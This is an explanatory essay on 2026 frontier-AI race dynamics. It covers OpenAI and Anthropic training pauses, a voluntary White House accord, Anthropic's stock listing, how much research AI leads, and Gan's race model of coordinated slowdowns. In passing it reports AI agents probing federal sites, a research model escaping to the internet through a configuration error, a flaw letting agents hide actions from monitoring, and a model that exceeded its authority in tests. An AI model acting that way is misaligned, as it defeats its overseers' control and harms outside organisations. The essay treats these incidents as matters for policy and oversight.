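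Yet a few months later both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work. After the July breach OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some for its next model, Astra. It held back larger training runs until it had stricter security, and restarted the biggest one on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Smaller training runs and tests continued. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

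Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. OpenAI has since said the reason was a more recent escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

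OpenAI's pause in training frontier models lasted 11 days, until 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. They succeeded by using flaws unknown to the company, which it fixed before resuming training. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

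OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters carried on 28 September.

### An essay, an accord and a stock market listing

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports his argument that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment research. Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

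Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises its terms. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It does not require the companies to publish their audits and sets no limit on how fast they develop AI.

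Anthropic became the first leading AI developer to sell shares to the public when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. At $83 a share, the offering raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 but later lost about half of that gain, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026).

That day Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and not to give in to business or political pressure, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. The promise sounds stronger than the February policy, but he didn't name a test that would trigger a pause or anyone who could enforce one.

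Keeping the promise could be expensive. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, 47% more than in the quarter before. If revenue kept growing at that rate, a pause that delayed all the growth by two weeks would leave revenue about 6% lower at any later date, or roughly $1 billion lower in a $17 billion quarter. Shareholders may also become impatient if the share price falls, which is common after large listings. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study of 32 of the biggest listings, in which more than half the stocks fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year.

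Anthropic's new shareholders could also make the race slightly less hostile, because a developer that owns part of its rival loses less if the rival wins. This lowers e in the race model. Google and Microsoft were among the companies that privately bought a further $26 billion of Anthropic's shares. The effect is small because $26 billion is less than 2% of Anthropic's value. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the race model to a broader version of the idea, in which developers promise to share any exceptionally large profits.

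### How much of their own research AI leads

If AI did most of the research on its successors, a developer's small lead could grow quickly, and people would have less time to notice mistakes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that the company aims to build an automated AI researcher safely. The company's target date is March 2028.

Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to judge which work Claude led, so the same kind of system did the work and judged who led it. Outside researchers could provide a fairer check by rating a random sample of projects without knowing Claude's ratings.

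Even an accurate figure of 26% would not mean that research had become much faster. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, a project would take 74% as long, making research about 35% faster. AI may also help with the work that people lead, which would increase the gain, but many experiments have to wait for computing power, however quickly AI writes the code.

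OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security.

So far, outside measurements show no sustained speed-up in 2026. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability, and the best model's score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year. Late in that period, AI's share of the work at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to a quarter, yet the best score across the industry rose only slightly faster than before. This is not conclusive, because developers had done much of the research behind the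 September models before AI's share reached a quarter. A speed-up might still appear in the models of 2027.

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested AI's research more directly by giving agents the questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both of the results they were asked to judge. These are only two cases, but they suggest that AI can do a large share of the work before it can be trusted with the conclusions. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in software development, where AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%.

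### What the pauses reveal about competition

Competition weakened some commitments. Anthropic's February policy made pausing depend on its rivals, and seven months later the six companies agreed to audits but not to any limit on speed. Both fit the race model, but the pauses fit it less well, because OpenAI stopped valuable work without any guarantee that its rivals would do the same.

How strongly this counts against the model depends on how much the pauses reduced OpenAI's chance of winning the race, which Gan's paper offers a rough way to estimate. The paper models three equally advanced developers competing for a commercial prize, where a one-month head start multiplies a developer's odds against each rival by about 1.08. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If they had delayed all its work by that long, its chance of winning would have dropped from 33% to 32%. A year-long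 pause would have cut it to about 17%. Gan chose the strength of this effect to fit an assumed speed of racing, so the numbers are only an illustration. But they show why a company that accepts a pause of a few weeks might still refuse one of a year.

OpenAI paused after incidents that had become public or soon would, when prosecutors were taking an interest. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company. A company in that position may stop work to protect itself from lawsuits, even if it would have ignored the same danger if the public hadn't known about it.

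OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, since the company withheld a product because of what its own tests had found. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, because few customers would want an agent that goes beyond its instructions, especially one with access to their payments and email. Competition can therefore improve the control that customers notice, but it gives developers less reason to prevent harm to outsiders, such as Hugging Face in July, or harm that customers would discover only years later.

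So far, the developers have given up weeks of training and one launch. None has delayed long enough to lose its place among the leaders, though Anthropic's old promise might have required such a delay.

### What a binding rule would change

In the earlier race with three teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, where nobody knows any team's capability, a law requiring a safety level of 0.9 would cut the risk of disaster from 33% to 10%. Each team would still have a one-third chance of winning, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.44 to 0.60. The teams should therefore welcome the law, provided it binds all of them.

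The law also needs inspectors. If the other two teams obey it, a team that secretly cuts its own safety can raise its payoff from 0.600 to about 0.603. The gain is tiny, but if each team makes such cuts in turn, safety falls back to where it started. In a more hostile race, with e = 1, the best secret cut raises a team's payoff from 0.30 to about 0.38. The accord has no penalty for cheating. If inspectors caught half the cheats in this race, the penalty needed to deter them would be more than about 0.15, where 1 is the value of winning safely.

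Gan's model concerns speed. It covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which is close to post-human AI. Danger adds up over time to a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is now the mathematical constant of about 2.718 and has nothing to do with enmity. A developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers H by at least

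Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount on future profits, κ is the value of a head start and π is the prize's share of everything they stand to gain. With three developers, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.083. If one rule sets the pace for all of them, nobody can gain a head start and each month's effect on the whole industry counts in full. The threshold then drops to r, or 0.0025, so the industry would accept far more delay. Gan's main results are:

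| Arrangement | Computing power spent on making AI more capable | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% each | 75% |
| One developer almost stops, and its rivals respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for each rival | 57% |
| All spend 25% of computing power on safety instead of 5% | 75% each | 54% |
| A common rule that may delay AI by at most 12 months | 7.7% each | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% each | 6% |

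The second row shows why a company might not want to go first, since it would lose the race and achieve only 27% of what a common rule would. The third row is Gan's estimate of what audits like the accord's could achieve if they led to much more safety work, though the developers would cancel part of the benefit by racing faster. The fourth row comes closest to the extra year in Amodei's essay. The last is an almost complete halt, with 18 months of progress spread over 69 months.

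These probabilities depend on the 75% risk, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project rather than estimating it. If racing carried a 25% risk, a common rule would lower it to about 4%. The median estimates in the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites are only 5% to 10%, although these estimates are not based on such rapid progress. If the risk is below about 12%, competition for the prize no longer explains the assumed speed in Gan's model, because developers would go at least that fast just to earn their profits sooner.

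Gan also finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their research findings immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams learn how far ahead a rival is but do not receive its discoveries and cannot catch up. In the three-team example, revealing every team's capability would raise the risk from 33% to 53%, so inspectors should be careful about what they publish. They could tell the government whether each developer obeyed the rules without telling its rivals who was ahead.

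Outsiders would still need to hear about accidents. After the July breach, METR called for independent investigations that trace an agent's misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, whereas METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI.

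A limit on speed may be easier to check than a required level of safety. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes that governments cap developers' computing power by law and through features built into the chips, make developers account for what they use, and hold them strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous systems. He thinks governments could enforce this because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Gan's rule instead limits the share of computing that goes into research, which is probably harder to measure than the total because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Unlike a rule about product releases, either limit would cover models that a company never plans to sell, such as the one mainly responsible for the July breach.

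The United States could impose such rules on its own companies but not on developers in China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. Gan's common rule leaves out foreign competitors, so its benefits would shrink if they kept racing. An agreement between developers could also break competition law. Governments could avoid that problem by setting the pace themselves, but they would need inspectors in each other's data centres or a way to monitor the chips remotely.
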